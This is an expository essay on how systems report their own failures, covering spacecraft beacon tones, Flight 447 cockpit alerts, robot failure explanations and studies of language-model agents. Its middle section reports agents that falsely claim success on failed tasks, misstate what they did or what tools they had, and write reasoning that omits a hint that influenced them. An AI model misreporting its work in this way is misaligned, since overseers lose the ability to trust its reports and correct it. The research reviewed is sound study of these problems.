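
| Tone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything works as expected, and nobody needs to download engineering data. |
| Interesting | Something has happened that isn't urgent, such as a device resetting itself. Make contact when convenient. |
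| Important | Make contact within a certain time, or the spacecraft could deteriorate or lose data, for example because its memory is nearly full. |
| Urgent | A critical component has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover alone. Intervene immediately. |

Silence could mean that the tone system was off, the antenna was not pointing at Earth, or a fault had prevented the transmission.

When the fault-protection software could not correct a fault, it put the spacecraft into standby mode, and every standby mode produced the urgent tone. The tone was generic, like the vacuum cleaner's red light, so Earth received the same signal for a failure in the power distribution unit as for a jammed engine mount.

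This did little harm because the spacecraft sent a second report once controllers had pointed a large antenna at it. That report summarized what had happened since the last contact. If a reading had crossed its limit, the software collected minute-by-minute summaries of the relevant data from before and after the event. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of five minutes on either side. The software could also select readings according to what the spacecraft was doing, so it could use engine data while the engine was running and ignore it otherwise.

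The tone was useful even though it did not identify the cause of the fault. Deep Space 1 had a weak ion engine that had to run for much of the journey, and standby mode shut it down. The mission could tolerate losing only a few weeks of thrust, yet with one data download a week, the engine might be off for days before anyone noticed. A daily tone would shorten that delay, and the first response to any standby fault was to book a large antenna. On Flight 447, the right action depended on the fault, and there was no time for a second report.

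JPL reports that results from the flight experiments with the tones and summaries agreed well with pre-launch predictions. This is evidence that the technology worked, but it doesn't show how much faster engineers could diagnose a fault with it.

### Why a known cause goes unreported

Limited bandwidth is the most obvious reason, and Deep Space 1 allows a rough estimate of how far it goes. Four tones can carry 2 bits. The engineers' goal was to recognize a tone at the faintest usable signal after 1,000 seconds of listening. If the spacecraft had sent several tones in a row to identify one of $N$ faults, the time needed would have been about

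$$T = 1000 \times \left\lceil \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 N \right\rceil \text{ seconds}.$$

For 1,024 faults, this gives 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes, which is longer than the 30 to 60 minutes a day that the spacecraft sent its tone. For 16 groups of faults, it gives about 33 minutes, which could have fitted. The spacecraft therefore had too little bandwidth to report the exact fault, but probably enough to report its group.

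Engineers can also use the same two bits differently. Swartwout and Kitts's *A Beacon Monitoring System* describes a small Stanford satellite called SAPPHIRE that likewise had four beacon signals. It had only two operating modes, standard and safe, but the designers argued that the signals should correspond to the different actions the ground team might have to take, so they gave safe mode two signals. One meant that the computer had chosen safe mode, for instance because the battery was low, in which case the satellite's data were probably intact. The other meant that the computer had restarted and lost its clock, stored commands and data. Because the recovery depended on the cause, SAPPHIRE's signals conveyed something about it, whereas Deep Space 1 used one tone for every kind of standby.

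On Flight 447, the computers and the screen were in the same aircraft, so bandwidth can't explain why the pilots weren't told the cause. Part of the explanation is that the message identifying the probes was meant for maintenance staff. An A330 automatically sends fault messages to its airline by data link so that mechanics can use them. A log from BEA (2016), the French air accident investigation bureau, includes one that begins "PROBE-PITOT" and lists the three possible pairs of probes. The ground received it at 2:11:49, after a dozen messages about consequences such as the autopilot disconnecting, and almost a minute after the stall warning started. The message carries the time 2:10, so the aircraft had recorded the fault in the same minute that the autopilot disconnected. The message suited a mechanic, who needs to know which part to inspect after landing, but the pilots didn't get a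 simpler version that they could have used at once.

Another reason is that the software that detects a fault may be separate from the software that reports it. Deep Space 1's fault-protection monitors originally triggered the tones, but engineers separated the two programs after managers decided, about 18 months before launch, to redesign the flight software. This gave the engineers more freedom to choose which sensors the tone software watched, but the tone software could no longer use the monitors' diagnoses, and its own logic was much cruder. Apart from the standby modes, it chose tones by comparing readings with high and low limits, whereas the monitors could combine many values and conditions to determine which fault had occurred. Sherwood and colleagues advise future projects to integrate the two programs completely.

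Teams also tend to leave reporting software until last. The Deep Space 1 project classed the tone experiment as non-essential, and before launch the team tested only whether it interfered with the rest of the software. Problems found after launch then delayed its start. This order made sense for an experiment, since a spacecraft has to fly before it can report anything. But a team that treats failure reporting as an extra will find defects in the reporting software late, possibly during a failure.

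Finally, there may be no agreed word for the fault. On Flight 447 one co-pilot spoke of having "lost the speeds". Air France's procedure was for flight with doubtful IAS (indicated airspeed), and Airbus called its own "Unreliable speed indication". The ECAM displayed neither phrase. Its messages named the functions that had stopped working, so the crew had to work out that these losses had a common cause, name it and remember the matching procedure. NAV ALL SPD UNCERTAIN is a better label mainly because it names the condition the procedure covers.

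Even when a system has detected a fault and has a message for it, other alerts can also hide that message. On the A320, engine alerts had priority over NAV ADR DISAGREE and could keep it out of immediate view. The ATSB records that Airbus raised the priority of NAV ADR DISAGREE in response.

### Norman's argument about feedback

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued in *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990) that poor feedback was to blame for accidents of this kind, not too much automation, as people had claimed. In his view, automation could take over from people in normal conditions, but could not handle every abnormal one or keep people informed as a human colleague would.

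One of Norman's examples is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one outer engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the resulting pull to one side until it no longer could. The aircraft then rolled over and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control. Norman contrasts the autopilot, which made its corrections without reporting them, with a first officer flying for the captain. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to steer harder and harder to keep the aircraft straight, and the captain would have had time to look for the cause.

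Flight 447 supports Norman's argument in one respect, since the computers had relevant information that never reached the crew. But the failure was sudden rather than gradual, so a running commentary would have had little to warn of. The crew also had plenty of signals, including alarms, flags and a screen full of messages. *Automation Surprises* (1997), by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, develops this point by distinguishing the availability of data from *observability*, which depends on how much mental work a person has to do to extract meaning from the data. A cockpit can display a great deal and still have poor observability. This refines Norman's argument more than it contradicts it, because he also wanted feedback that suited the situation, not simply more of it.

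Norman saw two solutions, making automation less intelligent or making it more intelligent. Aircraft designers have mostly chosen the second. According to Airbus, the autopilot required at least two independent and consistent sources of airspeed until a recent modification. For the A330-900, Airbus now offers a version that stays engaged with only one source left and can hold the aircraft level even with no air data. With such a system, iced probes need not cause a sudden handoff to startled pilots. Avoiding that handoff would help a crew in Flight 447's position more than any on-screen message.

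It could also bring back the silent compensation that Norman warned about. According to an EASA certification document, the Airbus A350 replaces failed air data with valid data "without indication to the flight crew". This spares the pilots an alert that requires no action, but they may not realize that the aircraft has one backup fewer. FlightGlobal reports that EASA has proposed conditions for a system that protects an aircraft that has no reliable airspeed source. One condition is that the system must clearly indicate when the crew has to take a dedicated action. Norman would also have wanted the pilots to be told about failures that the aircraft had handled for them.

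## Whether a system's account of its own failure is true

On Flight 447, the computers recorded the fault but gave the pilots no explanation. By contrast, an overseer who asks why a *language-model agent* failed will nearly always get a fluent answer, though it may be wrong. In such an agent, a large language model chooses an action, such as running a command or clicking a button, reads the result and chooses the next action until it stops. The answer is fluent because the same model usually writes the report.

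### Plausible and faithful accounts

An account is *plausible* if a reader would accept it as an explanation, and *faithful* if it names the actual cause of the behavior. Suppose a manager asks an agent to total last month's sales and save the report in the team's folder. The agent misreads the instruction and tries to save the report in the finance department's folder, which it has no permission to change. The operating system returns "permission denied", and the agent reports that it couldn't save the file because it lacks permission.

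The agent misread the instruction, so the remedy is to correct the folder. Its account is plausible and includes a real error message, but if the manager grants the permission, the report will end up in the wrong folder and the agent will have access to files it doesn't need.

A language model makes this mistake partly because it generates its report from the text in its context, which includes the instruction, its own earlier output and the messages its tools returned. "Permission denied" is part of that text, so the model can quote it. No tool returned a message about the wrong folder, because the operating system has no record of which folder the manager meant. To find the real fault, the model would have to compare the folder name with the instruction, which it has already misread once.

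Faults of this kind are common. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 204 failed runs of computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Human annotators traced 110 of the failures to the agent's own reasoning and control of the task, for example because it had dropped part of the task or misjudged its progress. They put external problems, such as a failed tool, in a separate category. So more than half of the runs probably produced no error message that identified the cause.

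### Failures that agents report as successes

An agent may also fail to mention that anything went wrong. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran a computer-use agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus on 361 desktop tasks. Its mean score was 82.9, against a human reference of 72.4. It failed to complete 71 tasks but reported success on 64 of them. Of the other seven, six ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model.

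The mechanism above doesn't fully explain this, because the agent's own text often showed signs of trouble. In one failed run the model wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported that the task was done. Phrases about changing course or being stuck appeared in 83% of the failed runs but also in 45% of the successful ones, so an overseer can't treat every such phrase as an admission of failure. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception.

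The same system did better when it had to judge a task before starting. A preliminary check using the same model refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. This suggests that a separate step used only for judgment can catch problems that the final report leaves out, although some impossible tasks are easier to recognize than a mistake halfway through a possible one.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a similar gap in agents that do research. In 82.5% of analyses, the agent identified a critical problem when it reviewed its own work but still reported its original conclusion. The agent's own files already contained the evidence against most of the faulty claims.

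Users also complain about false reports. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 failures in which an agent had handled a task in ways the user didn't expect. In 10.3% of them, the agent misrepresented what it had done, for instance by reporting that it had updated a file it had not touched. Including false statements about the agent's tools, surroundings or references brings the total to 17.3%. One user's agent claimed that it couldn't send email although it had a connection to Gmail, a false explanation that could lead an overseer to look for a missing tool.

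These percentages are shares of the complaints, not of the tasks that agents perform. People post about what annoys them, and they can only post about false reports that they have caught. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated misrepresentation of completed work as relatively severe and hard to notice. The most characteristic remedy for misrepresentation was to check the agent's work by hand. One participant routinely reviewed the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

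### Whether a model can report its own reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer might hope to find the true cause of a failure there. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the answer the hint pointed to, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, the written reasoning argued for the answer without mentioning the hint. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make the reasoning even less informative.

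Experiments on *introspection* test whether a model has any access to its own internal states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept. He then added this pattern to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected anything unusual. Since the concept appeared nowhere in the text, the model could not get the answer by rereading the conversation. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, identified the concept about 20% of the time.

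Another of Lindsey's tests comes closer to a failure report. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had also added matching activity inside the model at an earlier point, the model tended to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. So a model's account of its past output can draw on its earlier internal states as well as on the text, but it can also give a reason for something the model did not write.

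Models may also contain useful information about failures that their answers leave out. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave small open models records of other agents' failed runs and asked which step had caused the failure. They also trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to find the faulty step. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best prompt found the right step in 14.3% of short records, and the probe in 47.6%. The researchers then strengthened the link between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the mistake and those that wrote the answer, which raised the model's own score to 30.2%.

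They call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The name may overstate the gap, because the probe learned from examples in which humans had marked the faulty step, while the prompted model had no such training. Some of the probe's advantage could come from learning what annotators tend to mark. The improvement in the model's own answers is better evidence that the model had information it wasn't using, though that method also used marked examples to choose which parts to connect. The probes covered only models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the gap could be wider or narrower in larger models.

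### Finding the step that went wrong

Even without introspection, a model might find the cause of a failure by analyzing the record of the run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard test of this ability, a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together, for example one that plans and another that browses the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

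The benchmark defines the responsible step by what would happen if somebody corrected it. Let $\tau$ be the record of a run, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that would result from replacing the action of agent $i$ at step $t$ with a correct one. The action is a *decisive error* if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

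If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the answer. In the sales example, choosing the finance folder is a decisive error, because choosing correctly would have put the report where the manager wanted it.

In 2025 the best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Most of the tests used GPT-4o. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not do consistently better. Newer models have improved a great deal, as these results for finding the exact step show:

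| Model or method | Short runs | Long runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, best results | 25.5% | 8.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.8% | 18.9% | *FALAT* |
| FALAT, a structured search | 46.0% | 29.1% | *FALAT* |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | Zheng and colleagues |
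| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | Zheng and colleagues |

*FALAT* (2026) concluded that larger models alone do not reliably solve the problem and that a structured search through the record helps. The newest models now reach similar scores with a plain prompt, though the comparison is rough because the studies did not all use the same test cases. Zheng and colleagues' scores on long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests they tested only 28 such runs. If so, the best and worst of their five newest models differ by four runs.

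Some of the remaining errors may be due to the benchmark itself. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of its cases and judged the official answer uncertain in 14. In several runs, the agents had tried one plan after another, each with its own mistake, so no single step was responsible. In one run, a supervising agent told another to click on a control that didn't exist, and the second agent clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem, so either could be blamed. GPT-5 matched the official answer in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the others. Even a system that diagnosed every failure correctly would therefore probably score well below 100% on the full benchmark.

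Who&When's records are also incomplete, because they contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and context it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of Who&When's cases impossible to diagnose reliably. They built a new benchmark of 220 failures with complete records. A diagnosing agent found the step responsible for the failure in 17% of cases when given only the agents' outputs and in 30% when given the full record. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised the score to 33%.

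More evidence isn't always enough, because a model can consider the true cause and still choose another. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) tested agents that use analysis tools to search for root causes. In 84–95% of the runs where Qwen3.7-Plus named the wrong location, it had considered the true root cause. The paper suggests giving such agents tools that look for evidence against an explanation, since more of the same analysis adds little.

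### A second agent that explains the first

If an agent can't reliably explain its own failure, another agent could watch it and write the explanation. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes this for agents that people build without programming. The second agent steps in when the first repeats an action too often, takes too long or faces a task that seems too complex. It hands the task to a human with a summary of what the first agent was trying to do and why it couldn't continue.

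In Xu's experiment, the success rate rose from 75.8% to 83.6% with the second agent. But only 3 of the 517 monitored runs ended in a handoff, and one of those counted as a success, so handoffs can't explain why there were 39 fewer failures. The unmonitored runs took an average of 10 microseconds, far too little time for a language model to respond, which suggests that Xu simulated the agents. Xu measured success rates, running times, retries and handoffs, none of which shows whether the summaries were true.

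Xu's second agent sees the first one's plan, next action and recent history, all of which the first agent also has, but unlike the first, it can reliably count repetitions and measure time. A monitor can also compare a run with earlier ones. The one built by Kumar and colleagues reads screenshots, timing and written reasoning, and raises an alarm when they depart from the pattern of successful runs. In tests it detected 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, with false alarms in 6.6% of successful runs. The overseer still can't tell from the alarm what caused the failure.

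The debugger in *CUADebug* does try to identify the cause. It can look at the screen before and after any step and compare what the first agent intended with what happened, so it could catch a click on the wrong button that the first agent took for the right one. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 144 failures of a Claude 4.5 Sonnet agent. It gave both the same step and the same type of error as the human annotators in 15–19% of cases, depending on the model that ran it, compared with 5–11% for a single prompt without the inspection tools. The annotators, working separately, had agreed with each other on the step in about 86% of cases. Inspection helped, but most of the debugger's diagnoses still differed from the human ones in the step, the type of error, or both. The models in this test were older than the best ones in the table above.

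A system can identify the correct step and type of error but still explain the failure incorrectly. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore also scores the stated reason and the proposed correction, using GPT-5.1 to rate them from 1 to 10 against reference answers. Two other models, used as judges, ranked the diagnosing systems in much the same order, so the ranking doesn't depend heavily on the choice of judge. But judges that read only text could share a preference for explanations that sound right.

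A second agent also can't observe the first agent's reasons directly. It infers them from a record, as a human investigator would, and produces its own report through the same kind of text generation. Any advantage it has comes from extra evidence, such as screenshots, complete inputs or a rerun of the task.

### Whether the repair works

An overseer who only wants the task finished might not care whether an account is faithful, because a wrong explanation can still lead to the right repair. If an agent attributes a failure to a slow website when it actually clicked too early, waiting longer would fix either problem. Some repairs need no explanation. Kumar and colleagues turned 23 of 70 failures into successes by replacing the planning part of their agent with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.

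The *CUADebug* experiments give this objection some support. Zhang and colleagues restarted the 144 failed runs shortly before the mistake and gave the agent different kinds of help:

| Diagnosis given to the agent | Runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 20 (13.9%) |
| The agent's own | 22 (15.3%) |
| The debugger's | 41 (28.5%) |
| A human annotator's | 46 (31.9%) |

The debugger's diagnoses were nearly as useful as the human ones, although most did not match them exactly. One likely reason is that advice about a neighboring step may lead to the same correction, and with its best model the debugger came within two steps of the human answer in 48% of cases. The agent's own diagnoses, however, were hardly better than none. The comparison is imperfect because the format of the advice differed and the debugger's runs restarted from the step it had chosen, while the others restarted from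 the step chosen by humans.

Anyone who can run the task again can check whether a repair works. Ma and colleagues use this to test diagnoses. Their method edits the instruction or plan suspected of causing the failure, then reruns the task from that point. It turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. It could confirm or refute 30–60% of the diagnoses and left the rest undecided.

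A single successful rerun is weak evidence for a diagnosis, just as a robot vacuum that starts again after a reset may still have flour on its sensor. The figures from *CUADebug* allow a rough estimate. Suppose a correct diagnosis leads to success as often as a human one did, and a wrong diagnosis as often as none at all. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{wrong})} \approx \frac{0.319}{0.139} \approx 2.3.$$

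An overseer who thought the diagnosis was 50% likely to be right should be about 70% confident in it after one successful rerun. If the rerun fails instead, their confidence should fall only from 50% to about 44%, because the agent often fails even with good advice. Several reruns would give stronger evidence, but they require restoring the starting conditions, which is impossible if, for example, the agent has already emailed a thousand customers.

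Checking the repair also doesn't show whether the agent will make the same mistake on its next task. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) test this in *ProbeAgent* by building new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change everything else. If an agent supposedly forgets to save its results after a calculation, they might replace a spreadsheet with a database and see whether it forgets again. They count an error as recurring if it returns in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three.

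Of the 119 explanations tested, 20 (16.8%) met this standard, 48 (40.3%) did not recur in any new task, 26 recurred in too few tasks, and 25 had fewer than three tests. An explanation that never recurs could still be correct about the original run if the mistake depended on something peculiar to that task, but it gives the overseer little reason to change how the agent handles other work.

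## Explaining the cause so that the human can find the remedy

A failure report can be true but unhelpful if it leaves out the cause. If a household robot reports only that it could not find the milk, the owner knows what failed but not why. The milk might be behind a cereal box or still at the shop, and the owner has to do something different in each case. If the robot adds "because it is hidden from view", the owner knows to move the box.

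### What the failed action leaves open

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, tested this distinction with 45 people. They showed them videos of a simulated robot failing to fetch objects in a kitchen, with one of three kinds of message: none, the failed action, or the failed action and its cause. Each message that named only the action could have two causes:

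| Failed action | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Could not move its arm to the object | The object is too far away, or too close to other objects |
| Could not detect the object | The object is not there, or something hides it |
| Could not navigate to the object | The robot is lost, or its motors are malfunctioning |

If all six causes are equally common, a person with no other clues would guess the right one a sixth of the time. Knowing which action failed raises this to half the time, removing $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ of the $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits of uncertainty. The person needs the remaining bit to decide, for instance, whether to bring the object closer or clear a space around it.

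Das and colleagues reported that people chose the right remedy significantly more often when the message included the cause than when it named only the failed action. But people found the choice easier with either kind of message than with none. So naming only the failed action can make a remedy seem easier to find, even though it doesn't help people find the right one as reliably as including the cause does.

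### The five-condition experiment

The same researchers ran a larger study in 2021, *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*. Their simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and six causes much like those above could stop it. This time some messages also included *history*, meaning the last action that had succeeded. They called the circumstances behind the failure *context*. For a hidden object, the five conditions were roughly these:

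| Condition | Message |
|---|---|
| None | No explanation |
| Action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Context | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden. |
| Action with history | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object. |
| Context with history | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden. |

The researchers recruited 80 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants watched three successful runs and then diagnosed six failures without being given any explanation. The researchers excluded ten people who got all six right, since they were probably not novices. The other 70, with 13 to 15 in each condition, diagnosed twelve more failures with whatever message their condition provided. For each failure, they saw short animations and three views of the final scene, and had to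 identify the cause and a remedy. The researchers measured how much each person improved on their earlier score.

People given context improved more at identifying the cause than people given only actions ($p = 0.014$) or nothing ($p = 0.0012$). The results for choosing a remedy were weaker. Context helped more than no explanation ($p = 0.007$), but its overall effect was only a trend, and the researchers reported no significant advantage over naming the action. These results favor context less than the 2020 result did, although a study with groups this small could easily miss a real difference.

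History had a significant overall effect on finding the cause ($p = 0.04$) but not on choosing the remedy ($p = 0.25$). If history made no difference to the remedy, chance would still produce an effect at least this large in about one experiment in four. People who received history chose better remedies than people who received no explanation. But their messages also named the failed action, and half of these people were told the cause too, so this comparison can't show the effect of history alone.

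The study also separated faults that a person could see, such as an object out of reach, from hardware or software faults that didn't show in the scene. For the invisible faults, context with history improved both the diagnosis and the choice of remedy compared with no explanation. For the visible ones, it improved the diagnosis but did not significantly improve the choice of remedy. This makes sense, because an owner who can see a cereal box in front of the milk gains little from a message about it. But it doesn't prove that explanations help more with invisible faults, since a result can reach significance in one group and narrowly miss it in another by chance.

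### Generating the messages automatically

The researchers had written all these messages by hand. They then trained a neural network to produce the version with context and history from data about the robot, such as its speed, its distance from the object and which actions had succeeded. They trained ten versions of the network on kitchen failures and tested them on failures in an office that was not in the training data. On average, the output exactly matched the correct wording 81.81% of the time. Some errors would have suggested the wrong remedy, such as describing a hidden object as too far away.

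In a second experiment, 41 people diagnosed the office failures with handwritten messages, generated messages or none. Both kinds of message helped people find the cause. People with handwritten messages were also significantly better at finding the remedy than people with none ($p = 0.038$), while the improvement with generated messages was not quite significant ($p = 0.060$). The researchers concluded that the two kinds were equally effective because they did not differ significantly, but with only 12 to 15 people in each group, the experiment couldn't rule out a moderate difference. The researchers had also picked the network that scored best on the same office failures shown to participants, so an average network would probably have done worse.

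Both experiments made the overseer's job easier than it would be in a home. Every failure had one of six known causes, and each cause had one correct remedy. Participants also never had to carry out the remedy. But they could not walk around the robot or move things to see what was wrong, as an owner could.

### When "because" doesn't introduce a cause

A message can sound like an explanation but name only a failed action. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, showed 186 people videos of a real robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray called a caddy. They compared three kinds of message. The first was generic, "I could not complete my task." The second had the form "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw", where the reason given is just another failed action. The third gave the actual cause, such as the caddy being too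 far away, and added what the robot would therefore be unable to do.

After each video, participants chose the cause of the failure from a list. These are the shares who chose correctly:

| Actual cause | Generic signal | Failed action | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screws in the bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Naming the failed action helped people little more than the generic signal did, and no more when someone had moved the bin. When the bin was empty, it misled people. About 52% of those who heard that the robot couldn't detect a screw concluded that the bin held screws the robot had failed to see, compared with 5% of those who heard the generic signal. They might have adjusted the camera or the lighting when the robot needed more screws. Even among those who heard the real cause, 27% drew the same wrong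 conclusion.

People also judged their own understanding poorly. Those who heard the generic signal rated their confidence in their diagnosis at an average of 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, but only about 39% of their answers were correct. Those who heard the cause averaged 6.0, and about 73% of their answers were correct. An overseer who gets a bad failure report may therefore try the wrong remedy instead of asking for more information.

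### When the robot should explain

The message that named the cause in this experiment also came earlier than the other two, which appeared only after an action had failed. The robot's software was a *behavior tree*, which divides a task into subgoals and actions. For the early messages, LeMasurier and colleagues added routines that kept checking the assumptions behind each action, such as whether the screw was within reach. If a check failed, the robot could report the problem before attempting the action.

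An early report could save an overseer time, because they could push the caddy closer before the robot had to stop. Participants preferred its timing, rating it 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.4 for the report of the failed action and 3.8 for the generic signal. But timing and content changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Content seems to influence ratings of timing, since the two late messages came at the same point in the task and people still rated the more informative one as better timed. One participant complained that the robot stood still for a long time and then gave no explanation. People may be more willing to wait for a message if it tells them something useful.

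A robot can use this waiting time to run further checks or try to solve the problem itself. Several participants thought a delay was reasonable for that purpose. A robot that reported every doubtful assumption immediately would also interrupt people about problems it was about to solve.

For a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation*, Ngo (2024) asked 24 people when a robot should explain itself. 79% wanted an explanation whenever something unexpected happened, 17% wanted it at the end, and only one person wanted it beforehand. This seems to conflict with the preference for early messages, but the participants had only seen a robot explain failures after they occurred, so they had no early warning to compare.

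### Gestures, projections and speech

Participants in Ngo's study stood across a table from a robot that was picking up blocks. It failed in four ways: a block was out of reach, a block was too wide, a block slipped from the gripper, or the robot tried to grasp a block that wasn't there. It then explained the failure by looking at the spot, by looking and moving its arm, by looking while a projector displayed an image on the table, or by looking and speaking.

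Participants rated speech as closest to how a person should explain the same failure, by 2.0 to 2.5 points on a seven-point scale. They also wanted robots to announce failures aloud, and 75% wanted a sound to get their attention first. Sound is practical because someone looking elsewhere will miss a gesture. But Ngo measured what people thought of the explanations, not whether they could identify the fault.

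The four spoken messages also differed in what they explained. "My arm cannot reach the block" gives a cause, but "I was unable to grasp the block" only repeats what participants had just watched. When the robot reached for a block that wasn't there, it announced that its camera wasn't working, although the staged fault was a hallucinated block. An owner who believed this message might clean or replace a working camera. The projected images were sometimes more precise. For a block out of reach, a red arc on the table marked how far the arm could extend, so a person could see how far to move the block.

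### Motion that shows what the robot cannot do

Robots can also use motion to show why they are stuck. A stopped robot no longer shows what it was trying to do, so Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, had the robot make a new movement after it got stuck. If a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot keeps its hand on the cup and repeatedly raises its elbow, much as a person might strain at a heavy suitcase.

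The software calculates this movement for each task. Let $x_f$ be the point where the hand gets stuck and $x_d$ the point it was meant to reach. Leaving out a term that keeps the motion smooth, the software looks for a movement $\xi$ that solves

$$\min_{\xi} \sum_{b} d\big(\Delta_b(\xi),\, x_d - x_f\big) \quad \text{while the hand stays at } x_f.$$

Here $\Delta_b(\xi)$ is the distance and direction that body part $b$ moves, where $b$ is the elbow, shoulder or base. The cost $d$ is low when a part moves far in the direction the hand should have gone. When a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot raises its elbow, and when a shelf won't move, the whole robot leans forward.

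Kwon and her colleagues showed 120 people videos of five such tasks. Half saw these movements, and half saw a robot that repeated the failed action. Of those who saw the movements, 95% correctly chose what the robot was trying to do, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated action. People also ranked five possible reasons for the failure, including a software crash and waiting for permission. The correct reason had an average rank of 2.0 among those who saw the movements and 3.0 among the others.

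A person watching the movement can't tell whether the cup is too heavy or the robot is too weak, and Kwon and colleagues accepted both as reasonable answers. The difference might not matter to someone who only wants to lift the cup for the robot, but it would matter to someone deciding whether to send the robot for repair. The method also applies only when something stops the hand from moving to its target, so it can't show that the robot has lost its grip or failed to see an object.

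Ordinary behavior seems to be much less informative. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns from human demonstrations how to carry a mug across a table. If the mug stays upright in every demonstration but passes a laptop at widely varying distances, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or forgot about it. The software uses this variation to find the aims that the demonstrations left unclear, and the robot then names one, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop."

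Twelve people gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry the mug in its current flawed way, and after hearing it name the aim it was unsure about. The robot's learned behavior improved only when it named the aim. Watching the flawed behavior was no better than having no guidance, even though the researchers had reminded everyone of all four aims beforehand.

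The improvement was small, about 2% of the range between the best and worst paths. It depended partly on software that gave extra weight to the named aim. The software could do this only because the robot had told people what to concentrate on. The researchers made sure that the robot always named the right aim, so the result shows the value of a correct diagnosis but not how often the robot would reach one.

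### Explaining a workaround

Some robots try another way of doing the task before anyone comes to help. The overseer then needs a different explanation, because they have to decide whether to accept the result. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) gave 162 people short stories about such robots. In one, the owner asks for the groceries to go on the kitchen counter, but someone else in the household is painting the counter and has told the robot not to use it. The robot puts the groceries on the table instead.

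When the robot named only the type of problem, such as a conflict with an existing rule, 58% of participants found the explanation helpful. The share rose to 83% when it gave the reason for the conflict, and to 93% when it also explained why it had chosen the workaround. One participant who had heard only about a rule asked, "but what rules? Why?" Without the reason, people could mistake a deliberate choice for a malfunction.

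Explaining a bad workaround didn't make it acceptable. In another story, a robot that couldn't walk the dogs opened the back door to let them out, and 65% of participants judged this inappropriate. The dogs could run away, and the open door left the house unsecured. In a follow-up study with a physical robot, five of the eight people who considered safety risks like this one thought the robot shouldn't attempt a workaround in such cases, and several wanted it to stop and consult them.

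Lee and colleagues measured trust, satisfaction and opinions about fictional situations. Their results are good evidence of what people want to know about a workaround, but weaker evidence that the explanations would help anyone correct one.

### Engineers and homeowners

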